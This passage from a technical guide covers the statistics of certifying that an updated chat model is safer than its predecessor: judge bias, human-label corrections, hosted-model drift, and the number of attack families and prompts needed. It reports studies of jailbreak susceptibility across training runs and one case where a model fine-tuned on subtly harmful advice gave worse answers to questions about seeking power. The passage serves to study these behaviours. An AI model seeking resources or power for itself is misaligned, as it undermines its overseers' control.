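Zhou and Wang also tried a more cautious rule, which computes a threshold for each known group and uses the strictest. Failures in the simulation fell to between 0% and 7%. But at the 10% limit, the Clopper–Pearson version accepted 2% of inputs, down from 62%. The rule still has no formal guarantee for untested groups.

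## Judge errors and changes in the tested system

The bounds so far assume that the judge's labels are correct and that each version stays the same throughout the test. They allow for chance in the choice of prompts or families. But if the judge is harsher on one version, that bias is present in every repetition, so adding prompts only brings the bound closer to the wrong value. A hosted model that changed between the two runs causes the same problem.

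### From true rates to observed rates

A judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of truly unsafe responses that it marks unsafe. Its specificity, c, is the share of truly safe responses that it marks safe. In practice, "truly" means according to a better reference, such as careful human reading. If a version's true unsafe rate is u, then

observed rate = s × u + (1 − c) × (1 − u).

The first term counts the unsafe responses that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. In the running example, suppose the true rates are 6% and 4%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% for both versions. The measured rates are then 6.34% for the old version and 4.56% for the new one, an improvement of about 1.8 points instead of 2.0.

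When both versions have the same s and c, the false alarms largely cancel and the formula simplifies to

observed gain = (s + c − 1) × D.

The factor in brackets is called Youden's J, here 0.89. It lies between 0 and 1 for any judge better than guessing, so a judge with the same error rates on both versions shrinks the difference between them without reversing it. This makes non-inferiority easier to show, because a true loss looks smaller. With a J of 0.5, a true loss of 2 points would appear as a loss of 1 point.

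Random labelling errors also create discordant pairs. If the judge errs independently on the two responses to a prompt, the share of discordant pairs rises from 5% to 6.7%. Together with the smaller gain, this lowers L from 1.18 to 0.83 points, so the developer loses the 1-point certificate.

Unequal errors can do more damage. The table assumes independent prompts and true unsafe rates of 6% and 4% throughout.

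| Judge's errors | Old version, observed | New version, observed | Observed gain (points) | L (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00% | 4.00% | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% for both | 6.34% | 4.56% | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| Same, but specificity 98% on the new version | 6.34% | 5.52% | 0.82 | −0.19 |
| Same, but specificity 98% on the old version | 7.28% | 4.56% | 2.72 | 1.71 |
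| Same, but sensitivity 80% on the new version | 6.34% | 4.16% | 2.18 | 1.22 |

A one-point difference in the judge's specificity shifts the observed gain by almost a full point, as much as the margin, because nearly all responses are safe and could be wrongly flagged as unsafe. At an unsafe rate of 4%, sensitivity would have to differ by 24 points to have the same effect.

Suppose the true failure rate falls by exactly 1 point, from 5% to 4%, and the judge's specificity is 98% on the old version and 99% on the new one. The developer would falsely certify "safer by more than 1 point" in about 42% of repetitions instead of the intended 5%. With more prompts, that share would approach 100%.

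### When a judge treats two systems differently

A judge's errors can differ between versions because the versions write differently. A new version might explain in its refusals why a request is dangerous, and a judge might mistake the explanation for help. The new version might also open with a disclaimer and then comply, and a judge might mistake that response for a refusal.

Kaya (2026) observed this second kind of error in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*. The study compared small chat models with compressed copies of themselves, after writing the first few words of a compliant reply for them. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful, compared with 38.3% under human labels. Many replies began like a refusal, started to comply and then reached the length limit. The compressed copy's increase in harmful replies was 6.2 points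 under the judge's labels and 19.4 points under the human labels (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Kaya was the only human labeller and the interval is wide, but the compressed copy was less safe under both sets of labels.

A judge with high overall accuracy can still have different error rates in different conditions. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then checked whether pressure in a follow-up prompt led them to make unsupported claims. The automatic scorer's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.916 out of 1. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six prompt conditions, but with so few responses per condition, a statistical test could not rule out equal rates.

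Crayton then compared the scorer with a second language model on the same 300 combinations of model and question. One form of pressure raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer's labels, but by only 2.3 points according to the second model's. The gap of 7.0 points has a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8. The bias in such a comparison equals the difference between the scorer's net errors in the two conditions, whatever its average accuracy. Because the reference labels also came from a language model, the study shows that the disagreement between the two judges varies by condition, but not which judge is right.

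Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested four models on clinical questions with an ordinary prompt and with one that told them to check whether they had enough evidence. A response was labeled unsafe if it gave a definitive answer without enough information, and physicians checked the labels. When the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, labeled 1,200 pairs, the unsafe rate was 49.3% with the ordinary prompt and 24.7% with the second, a drop of 24.6 points. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same responses, the drop was only 13.1 points.

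The physicians did not know which prompt had produced a response or how either judge had labelled it. In a sample chosen to contain more unsafe answers, GPT-5.4-nano caught all six that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but it also flagged 45% of the safe ones (a specificity of 55%). It could not have had this false-alarm rate under both prompts, because it marked only 24.7% of responses to the second prompt as unsafe. The physicians' sample was not representative, so the 45% does not carry over exactly, but the false-alarm rate probably depended on the prompt. In a separate review, two physicians looked at responses that GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe and Sonnet had not. They agreed with Sonnet on all 46 they could assess.

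The study compared prompts, not model versions. Both judges' scores showed a gain, but it was 13 points with one judge and nearly double that with the other. A pair of judges that differ this much might not agree that there was a gain if it were only one or two points.

### Correcting the gain with human labels

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of the confirmation pairs, reading both responses to each prompt in random order without knowing which version wrote which or what the judge decided. The human score minus the judge score, averaged over this sample, estimates the correction needed for the judge's bias. Adding it to the gain in judge scores on all 2,000 prompts gives a corrected estimate, whatever the pattern of the judge's errors. This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine a few reliable labels with many automated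 ones.

The correction has its own sampling error, which the bound must include. In the example with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the judge mislabels about 1.5% of each version's responses, so about 3% of pairs contain an error. With human labels on 400 of the 2,000 pairs, L is about 0.5 points. With human labels on 1,000 pairs, it is 0.97 points, just short of the margin. The judge's labels help, because the 400 human-labelled pairs alone would give an L of only 0.2 points.

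Kaya's sampling design uses human labels more efficiently. People label every pair whose two members the judge labelled differently, plus a random sample of the other pairs, weighted to represent all of them. In the example, people would label about 135 pairs of the first kind and 265 of the second. Under the normal approximation, these 400 pairs raise L to about 0.95. However, the 265 would contain only one or two relevant judge errors on average, too few for that approximation, so a careful bound would be lower.

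Labelling only the difficult responses would give a misleading correction. In Crayton's study, 63% of the scorer's positive labels under one form of pressure agreed with the reference in a sample rich in hard cases, compared with 97% in a balanced sample.

For a population certificate, the developer needs human labels from every attack family. The analyst corrects each family's gain separately and then applies the t bound to the 20 corrected gains. The spread of the corrected gains includes the error from human labelling as well as real differences between families.

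### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

The analyst can also estimate s and c from human labels and solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, devised for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and gives intervals that account for uncertainty in both the test data and the human-labelled calibration data. The correction also divides the standard error by J. Even if the analyst knew s and c exactly, L in the example would be 0.93 points, because the correction restores the size of the gain without removing the noise.

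Estimating s and c once and reusing them for both versions takes less work, but it can distort the comparison more than leaving the labels uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, however, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen on the raw labels and 33.0 points lower after the shared correction (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a small J enlarges any mismatch between the shared s and c and each model's own values.

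Correcting each model separately removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. A version of prediction-powered inference, also calibrated separately for each model, gave the right direction but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them. Sharing a correction requires that the interval for this difference include zero, but that isn't sufficient, because a difference too small to detect can still distort a close comparison.

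Two versions from one developer probably differ less than Gemma and Qwen. But to measure a difference between 98% and 99% specificity with a standard error of half a point, the developer would still need human labels on about 1,200 safe responses from each version. In Crayton's study, a correction based on 48 labelled responses per condition reduced an apparent difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

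*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a test that certifies whether one model's failure rate is below a tolerance. Using s and c estimated from human labels, the method first calculates the failure rate an imperfect judge would report if the true rate equaled the tolerance. It then lowers the passing threshold to allow for chance variation in the judge's labels and in the estimates of s and c.

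For example, suppose the tolerance is 5%, the judge labels 2,000 responses, and people label 400 others, of which 20 are unsafe. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, it would flag an average of 5.45% of responses from a model exactly at the tolerance. If the analyst knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, a model would pass if the judge flagged less than 4.6% of its responses. Because both are estimated from the 400 human-labeled responses, the threshold is 4.2%.

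In the experiments, this test had less power than variants of prediction-powered inference. Feng and colleagues accept the lower power because their test shows how good the judge is and whether a better judge would help. They assume independent samples and test a single failure rate, so a developer would have to extend the method to handle a paired gain and clustered prompts.

### Using several judges

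SURE, the release procedure of Han and colleagues, makes the judge part of the decision to release, block or escalate an update. In their trials, the test blocked the update in 56 of 120 combinations of model pair and judge. Five annotators then labelled 300 cases without knowing the judges' verdicts, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Comparing the verdicts with these labels showed that some judges were stable but uninformative. A judge that marks every response safe would give the same result every time and never block an update.

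A developer could name three judges in the plan and require the lower bound to clear the margin under each. As with separate tests on every slice, this needs no correction for multiple testing. The plan can also specify that people label the pairs on which the judges disagree. Judges can share a weakness, such as missing harm in a rare language, so the developer still needs human labels on some pairs where they agree.

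### Hosted models change

A certificate applies to a particular system, and a model's name may not identify that system. The responses users get from a hosted model also depend on its system prompt, filters, routing rules and serving software. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers and found none that fully connected a published safety evaluation to the system in service.

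A dated model snapshot can behave differently within days. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated an earlier study that gave GPT-4o the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. On 5 March 2026, 30.3% of 1,000 responses favoured diverting the tram. Nine days later, with the same snapshot, prompt and settings, 14% of 100 responses did. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's filters or serving software, but had not recorded the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI returns to identify the serving configuration.

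Other snapshots have been more stable. In *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, Pereira and Garcia (2026) reran a GPT-5.4 snapshot on 164 programming tasks after three to four months. The result was the same on 97.6% of tasks, while one task newly passed and three newly failed. But the 95% interval for the change in the pass rate ran from −4 to +1 percentage points, which is too wide to exclude a drift of one point.

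If a developer tested the old version in March and the new one in September, the measured safety gain would include the effects of any change in filters, serving software or judge. Interleaving the runs avoids most of this error. The test software sends each prompt to both versions within minutes, in random order, and later gives the judge all the responses mixed together. The effects of a change that applies equally to both versions then largely cancel out. Interleaving cannot remove the effects of a change to only one version, so the developer should also log the time, settings and system fingerprint of every response.

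Settings can hide a large difference between models even when nothing drifts. Kaplan trained one copy of a small Qwen model on medical advice that was 75% subtly harmful, and another only on correct advice. On questions about whether the model would seek resources or power for itself, the two were nearly indistinguishable when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. A certificate should therefore specify the reasoning setting, and a developer who offers both settings should test both.

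### Blocked and missing responses

When a provider's filter blocks a request, the user receives no harmful answer, so the block counts as safe in a certificate about the hosted service. But it is not evidence about the model itself, which someone else may run without the filter. The developer should report blocks separately for each version, because a stricter filter on the new version's endpoint could explain the entire safety gain.

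Leaving out requests without a clear answer can change a rate substantially. In Himmelreich's second session, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer to 69% of requests. It agreed to divert the tram in 14% of all requests, or about 45% of those it answered clearly.

Timeouts and cut-off responses may also be more common where answers are unsafe. In one of Afrasyab's human reviews, 21 of 90 responses were too incomplete to assess, and both judges had called a disproportionate share of these unsafe. To show how much this matters, the developer can calculate a worst case by counting every missing response from the new version as unsafe and every one from the old version as safe. In the example, if 20 of the new version's responses (1%) were missing and the analyst had counted them as safe, the worst-case gain would be 1.0 point instead of 2.0, which can be enough to use up the whole margin.

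### Comparing the old version with itself

A developer can measure part of this instability by running the old version twice and treating the second run as a new version. The true difference is zero, so a large measured difference means that something in the test is unstable. Kaplan's instrument for detecting drift in model behaviour includes such a null test, in which each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. On one set of questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

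Kaplan also ran the unmodified model in every session. That model's results varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so Kaplan does not count differences of that size as drift when the compared models ran on different instances. For a margin of 1 point, the developer should run both versions on the same instances.

The check works only if something can vary between the two runs. When Kaya turned off random sampling and regenerated 100 replies from each of two models on the same software, every reply matched the original. Kaya instead compared each model with a very lightly compressed copy that should behave almost identically. The judge's labels changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points, and every interval for the change included zero.

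A same-version check that finds no drift has limited value when the margin is small. By Kaplan's rule, a two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors. If the standard error is 0.5 points, that change is 1.4 points, which is larger than the margin. The developer should therefore report an interval for the same-version difference to show how large a drift the check could have missed.

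Comparing a version with itself cannot reveal some errors. For example, a judge may be harsher on the new version's style, but this check doesn't include the new version. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change, but the check cannot test whether they are the same. It also cannot detect correlation within attack families, because two runs of one version have no gains that could differ between families.

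The developer can run this check on discovery prompts before opening the locked set, ideally at the start and end of a period as long as the planned test. If the difference exceeds a limit set in the plan, the developer can look for the cause without having seen any confirmation outcomes.

### One checkpoint and the training behind it

A certificate covers the checkpoint that the developer tested, not the training method that produced it. Training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, so a second run of the same method could produce a model with different weaknesses. The certificate is therefore not enough to support the broader claims that developers often want to make, for example that a new safety dataset made the model safer.

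Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this with 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took models from three separate training runs on each of 25 collections of text, and made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. Each version answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of versions, they calculated the correlation between their non-refusal rates on individual prompts.

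| What differed between the two models | Average correlation | Best attack template stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order of examples in safety training | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Initial training run, same text | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Initial training run and text | 0.779 | – |

Which jailbreaks worked therefore depended much more on the training run than on the text. The choice of text mattered more for how often a model failed overall. It accounted for 49% of the variation between models, compared with 32% for the initial training run and 19% for the order of safety examples, though all three shares are uncertain. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may vary less.

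Suppose that repeating the same training method changes the unsafe rate with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the method were used to train two checkpoints, the second would be safer than the first by more than 1 point about 24% of the time. A certificate of "safer by more than 1 point" could therefore be correct for a checkpoint even if the change in training method had no effect. To credit the new method, the developer has to train several models with each method and treat each training run as a cluster.

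Pairing also works better when both versions come from the same initial training run, because they will probably fail on many of the same prompts, which keeps the standard error small. A new version trained from scratch shares fewer failures with the old one. Training history also affects the bias from choosing prompts on which the old version failed. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts on which one model failed most often and tested them on a model from another run on the same text. The second model failed about 7% less often. If the first model fails on 80% of those prompts, the second would look between 5 and 6 percentage points safer on them, even if the two were equally safe overall.

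## How many families and prompts are needed

A valid lower bound can still be very unlikely to clear the margin. Suppose the true gain in the running example is 2 points. With 2,000 independent prompts, the developer has a 64% chance of certifying "safer by more than 1 point". If the prompts instead come from 20 attack families and ρ is 0.05, the chance is about 20%. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test, and a common target is 80%.

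### The sample-size formula

The developer issues the certificate if the estimated gain exceeds m by at least 1.645 standard errors. The estimate varies around the true gain D, and in 80% of repetitions it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below D. The test therefore has 80% power if

D − m = (1.645 + 0.84) × SE = 2.49 × SE.

With a true gain of 2 points and a margin of 1, the standard error has to be 0.40 points. For G families of k prompts each, the squared standard error is σ²/(Gk) times the design effect. Substituting this and solving for G gives

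G = 6.18 × σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] / (D − m)²,

where 6.18 is the square of 2.49 before rounding. With σ² = 0.0496 and independent prompts, the developer needs about 3,070 prompts. With ρ = 0.05, 183 families of 100 are enough, or 445 families of 10.

The number of families needed depends most on the distance between the true gain and the margin, because the formula squares that distance. Halving it quadruples the number of families. The table assumes a true gain of 2 points and ρ = 0.05 for the families.

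| Claim | Distance to the margin | Independent prompts | Families of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer by more than 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 12,270 | 730 |
| Safer by more than 1 point | 1 point | 3,070 | 183 |
| Safer at all | 2 points | 770 | 46 |
| Not worse by more than 1 point | 3 points | 340 | 21 |

This explains why the 20 locked families could support non-inferiority but not superiority. With so few families, using the t multiplier raises the number in the last row by one or two. If the true gain equals the margin, the chance of a certificate stays at 5% no matter how many families the developer tests.

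The number of prompts needed also grows with σ², which is roughly the share of discordant pairs. If 10% of prompts were discordant instead of 5%, the developer would need twice as many prompts to confirm the same gain.

Miller gives a similar formula for detecting any difference between two models with a two-sided test. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 independent questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take nine times as many, or about 8,700.

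### More families or more prompts

Adding prompts to each family shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/k in the formula. The other term, ρ, stays the same, so the number of families needed never falls below a minimum. The table shows how many families the 1-point claim requires, with the total number of prompts in brackets.

| Prompts per family | Families at ρ = 0.01 | Families at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
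| 10 | 335 (3,350) | 445 (4,450) |
| 100 | 62 (6,200) | 183 (18,300) |
| 1,000 | 34 (34,000) | 157 (157,000) |
| Unlimited | 31 | 154 |

At ρ = 0.05, going from 100 to 1,000 prompts per family saves only 26 families and requires nearly nine times as many prompts.

The best number of prompts per family depends on what a new family costs. If building one costs c times as much as writing and running one more prompt, the total cost is lowest when

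k = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

For example, suppose a new attack takes as much work as 50 prompts. With ρ = 0.05, the best design then has 248 families of about 31 prompts each. It takes about a quarter less work than either 183 families of 100 or 445 families of 10.

These minimums apply to a certificate about a wider population of attacks. For a certificate about a fixed list, the developer needs about 2,900 prompts, or around 146 for each of 20 families, because the differences between families no longer count as error.

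Current safety benchmarks have far fewer than 154 families. Maple and colleagues analysed 11 attacks, after dropping a twelfth that their automated evaluator could not score properly. With 11 attacks and ρ = 0.05, a developer would have 80% power only if the true gain exceeded the margin by about 4 points, even ignoring the correlation from shared requests. BioDisclose has 24 scenarios in four framings, and RefusalBench has 47 bundles of prompts.

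Prompts are much easier to collect than attacks. The MLCommons jailbreak test builds on AILuminate, a general safety benchmark with more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language. That exceeds the 18,300 in the table, but a jailbreak test that used all of those prompts with 11 attacks would still have only 11 families. Maple and colleagues plan wider attack coverage and smaller margins of error for version 1.1.

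### Repeated answers remove only response noise

Asking a model the same prompt several times averages out the randomness in its answers, but provides no information about other prompts. In Miller's formula, if each version answers every prompt K times, the variance of a paired score is

ω² + (σ²_old + σ²_new)/K.

Here ω² measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from prompt to prompt, and the other two terms are the response noise of each version. Increasing K reduces only these two noise terms. In Miller's example with 198 questions, ten answers per question instead of one reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6.

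Suppose half of the variance in the running example is response noise. With ρ = 0.05 and 100 prompts per family, collecting unlimited answers to each prompt would reduce the requirement from 183 families to 168. With 10 prompts per family, it would reduce the requirement from 445 families to 292. But writing 20 prompts per family and asking each one once would do almost as well, requiring 299 families.

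Miller also advises against turning off random sampling just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Without sampling, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the response noise but triples the variance between questions, which repeats cannot reduce. If the deployed system uses sampling, the test would also measure behaviour that differs from the deployed system's.

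### Planning from the discovery data

The discovery data provide the inputs for the formula. The simplest input is S, the standard deviation of the family gains, because the number of families needed is then 6.18 × S² / (D − m)². In the example, S is 5.4 points at ρ = 0.05, which again gives 183 families.

If the confirmation families will have a different number of prompts, the developer also needs ρ. With s² for the average variance of scores within a family, the part of S² that comes from real differences between families is S² − s²/k. Then

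ρ = (S² − s²/k) / (S² − s²/k + s²).

To save money, a developer might estimate these variances from part of an older evaluation. Miller recommends drawing whole clusters, since picking scattered prompts would lose most of the information about correlation within clusters. The developer also needs several answers to each prompt to separate response noise from differences between prompts.

An estimate of S from 20 families is very uncertain. If the family gains are normally distributed, an observed S of 5.4 points has a 95% interval from 4.1 to 7.9. That interval corresponds to a ρ between about 0.025 and 0.11 and a requirement of 106 to 390 families. A cautious developer could plan with the upper 80% confidence limit for S, which raises the requirement from 183 families to 253. The interval is less reliable if the update completely fixes a few families and does nothing for the rest.

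Clustering also makes the estimated discordance rate less certain. If 5% of 2,000 independent discovery prompts are discordant, the 95% interval for the rate is about 4% to 6%. If discordance has a correlation of 0.05 within families, the interval widens to about 2.5% to 7.5%.

The estimated gain needs the most caution, because the developer chose the checkpoint for its good discovery result. If the discovery data show a gain of 3 points but the true gain is 2, a test planned for 3 points would use only 46 families and have about 35% power, not 80%. The developer should plan for a smaller gain, such as the smallest one that would justify the claim.

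### Dividing families between discovery and confirmation

With only 40 families and ρ = 0.05, no split is likely to confirm the 1-point claim. Even using all 40 for confirmation would give only about 30% power. The developer can build more families, settle for non-inferiority or limit the certificate to a fixed list.

With more families, the developer has to trade a better choice of checkpoint against a more precise test. Suppose the developer has 240 families and 20 checkpoints. The checkpoints' true gains average 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and their measurement errors are independent. The developer picks the one with the best discovery result. By a rough calculation at ρ = 0.05, the chance of certifying a gain above 1 point is:

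| Discovery families | Confirmation families | Chance of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 220 | 66% |
| 60 | 180 | 74% |
| 80 | 160 | 74% |
| 120 | 120 | 71% |

Using between a quarter and a third of the families for discovery works best here, but an even split lowers power by only about 3 points. The developer should therefore first work out how many families the confirmation test needs, and use the rest for discovery.

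### Tests that were too small

Every proposed update failed in the digit experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. In the first experiment, the proposals blended the old model with a version trained further on only half the digits. On separate data, the two kinds of blend averaged 94.9% and 94.8% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the old model. In the second experiment, the blends averaged 95.7% and 95.4%, both higher than the old model's accuracy.

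The test used far too few images. With the Hoeffding bound, the paper's sample-size formula requires about 30,600 images per digit to give a model with unchanged accuracy an 80% chance of passing on all ten digits. A tighter method would not have made 36 images enough, because even if an update made no new errors, an exact bound would need 99 images per digit to rule out a loss of more than the tolerated 3 points.

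Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Stateful CARS*, ran into the same problem with AI agents. Their method makes an agent's sequence of actions obey fixed rules, such as checking who owns an order before refunding it. A pilot study tested whether the method made the agent less useful, with tasks as the statistical unit. Over 90 paired runs, the average difference in reward was zero, with an interval of ±0.089. Shihab and colleagues left non-inferiority unresolved and estimated that they would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks. By the inverse-square rule, that would shrink the interval to about ±0.028 or ±0.009.

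Shihab and colleagues also tried a simplified version on 15 customer-service tasks, blocking actions that had already failed in similar situations. Claude Sonnet completed 8 tasks with it and 7 without, while Claude Haiku completed 1 with it and 3 without. Haiku's loss comes from two tasks that it completed only without the blocking, and the exact McNemar p-value is 0.5. If the tasks are independent, an exact one-sided bound allows a true loss of up to 36 percentage points. Shihab and colleagues treat both models' results as inconclusive.

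### A failed certificate is not evidence of harm

A new version can fail to earn a certificate because it is worse or because the test is too small. With 20 families and ρ = 0.05, a version that is truly 2 points safer than the old one fails to earn the 1-point certificate about 80% of the time, and a version that is no safer fails about 99% of the time. Failure is only about 1.25 times as likely for the version with no gain, so it does little to distinguish the two. With 183 families, failure would be about five times as likely for the version with no gain.

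To claim harm, the developer needs L′, the bound in the other direction. In the example at ρ = 0.05, the two one-sided bounds place the gain between −0.1 and 4.1 points. Someone who reads only "certification failed" would not know that the data are compatible with a gain of 4 points. Keeping the old version in service after a failed test is a sensible default, but the failure does not mean the new version is less safe.

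### Stopping early

Because these tests are expensive, a developer may want to check the results along the way and stop once the bound clears the margin. Doing this with the ordinary bound raises the error rate, because each look is another opportunity for the bound to clear the margin by chance. If the true gain equals the margin and the developer looks five times at equal intervals, the probability that at least one look produces a certificate is about 13% instead of 5%.

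A group-sequential design fixes the number of looks in advance and uses multipliers larger than 1.645. With five looks, one option is to use 2.12 every time. The O'Brien–Fleming design instead lowers the multiplier from 3.92 at the first look to 1.75 at the last. Its maximum sample is only a few per cent larger than that of a design with one look, and it can stop much sooner if the gain is larger than expected. Stopping early because success has become unlikely never increases the risk of a false certificate, so it needs no correction.

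These multipliers assume that each look adds new, independent evidence. For a claim about a wider population of attacks, each look must therefore add new families, or about 37 per look in the 183-family design with five looks. If the developer instead started with 20 families and added 20 prompts to each before every look, an unusually favourable set of families would skew all five results, and the multipliers would not correct for it.

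Anytime-valid bounds let the developer check the results any number of times, without a schedule. The betting bound on family gains already has this property, because by Ville's inequality a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20 times the initial stake. If the families are independent draws, the developer can recompute the bound after each one and stop at any time.

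### Labelling only the disagreements

DISCERN, the method in *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), combines an anytime-valid bound with a way to use fewer human labels. It runs the old and new models on the same stream of inputs. Only inputs on which their predictions differ can affect the difference in accuracy, and finding those inputs requires no labels.

The method has two stages:

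1. It calculates an upper bound on the disagreement rate. If the models disagree on fewer than 1% of inputs, the new one cannot be more than 1 point less accurate, so the developer can certify non-inferiority at that margin without any labels.
2. If they disagree more often, people label a random sample of the disagreements. Each labelled difference is divided by its probability of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The method updates an interval for the difference as labels arrive. It certifies the update once the interval excludes a loss above the tolerance, and raises an alarm once it excludes zero on the harmful side.

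A language-model judge can choose which disagreements people label first. A bad judge wastes labels but does not invalidate the bound, as long as every disagreement has a minimum chance of being selected. But the choice must not depend on the correct label. For example, sending a response for labelling because a user complained about it would bias the estimate.

Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of models, mostly small classifiers for text, documents and images, along with 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. At a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the harmless updates that could be certified needed no labels. Those whose disagreement rate was too high for the label-free stage needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every input. In the main tests, the interval excluded the true difference in one of 4,290 streams. The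 method detected 98.6% of losses of 2 points or more within 5,000 inputs.

In theory, the number of labels needed at a fixed tolerance grows with the square of the disagreement rate if the auditor can see the disagreements, and in proportion to the rate itself if not. At a disagreement rate of 5%, the saving is therefore about twentyfold, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

The method reduces the number of labels needed, but not the number of inputs. In the experiments at a 1-point tolerance, the number of labels was about 20,000 times the disagreement rate, which implies a stream of at least 20,000 inputs. That is more than six times the 3,070 independent prompts in the running example, where the true gain is also 1 point from the margin. Part of the difference arises because the method allows stopping at any time. The interval is cautious, as it was wrong far less often than the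 permitted 5%.

Balachandran excludes open-ended responses scored by a judge, so the guarantee does not cover most safety evaluations of chat models. Two versions rarely produce identical text, and if a judge calls both responses safe, one may still be unsafe. Labelling only the pairs with different verdicts would miss such errors. The free stage suits cases like Kadadekar's, where two systems produced byte-for-byte identical output.

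The guarantee also does not cover population claims when the data are clustered. The paper assumes that inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and the proof requires the expected difference on the next input, given everything seen so far, to equal the true difference. Attack families break this condition because if the new version has failed on ten prompts from a family, it will probably do worse than average on the next one.

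In Balachandran's experiments, when the expected difference changed in bursts, the interval missed the running average difference in 15.9% of streams. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs and judging each window separately reduced this to 6.5%. But restarting would not help a developer with only 20 families, because every window would still draw on the same families.

If the claim covers only a fixed list of families, the developer can restore independence by choosing a family at random at each step and then drawing a new prompt from it. For a claim about a wider population of families, each family has to count as one observation. People could still label only a sample of the pairs in each family, as in Kaya's design, using the family's weighted average in the bound. This would reduce labelling, but the developer would still need at least 154 families for the 1-point claim at ρ =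 0.05, and more with an anytime-valid bound.
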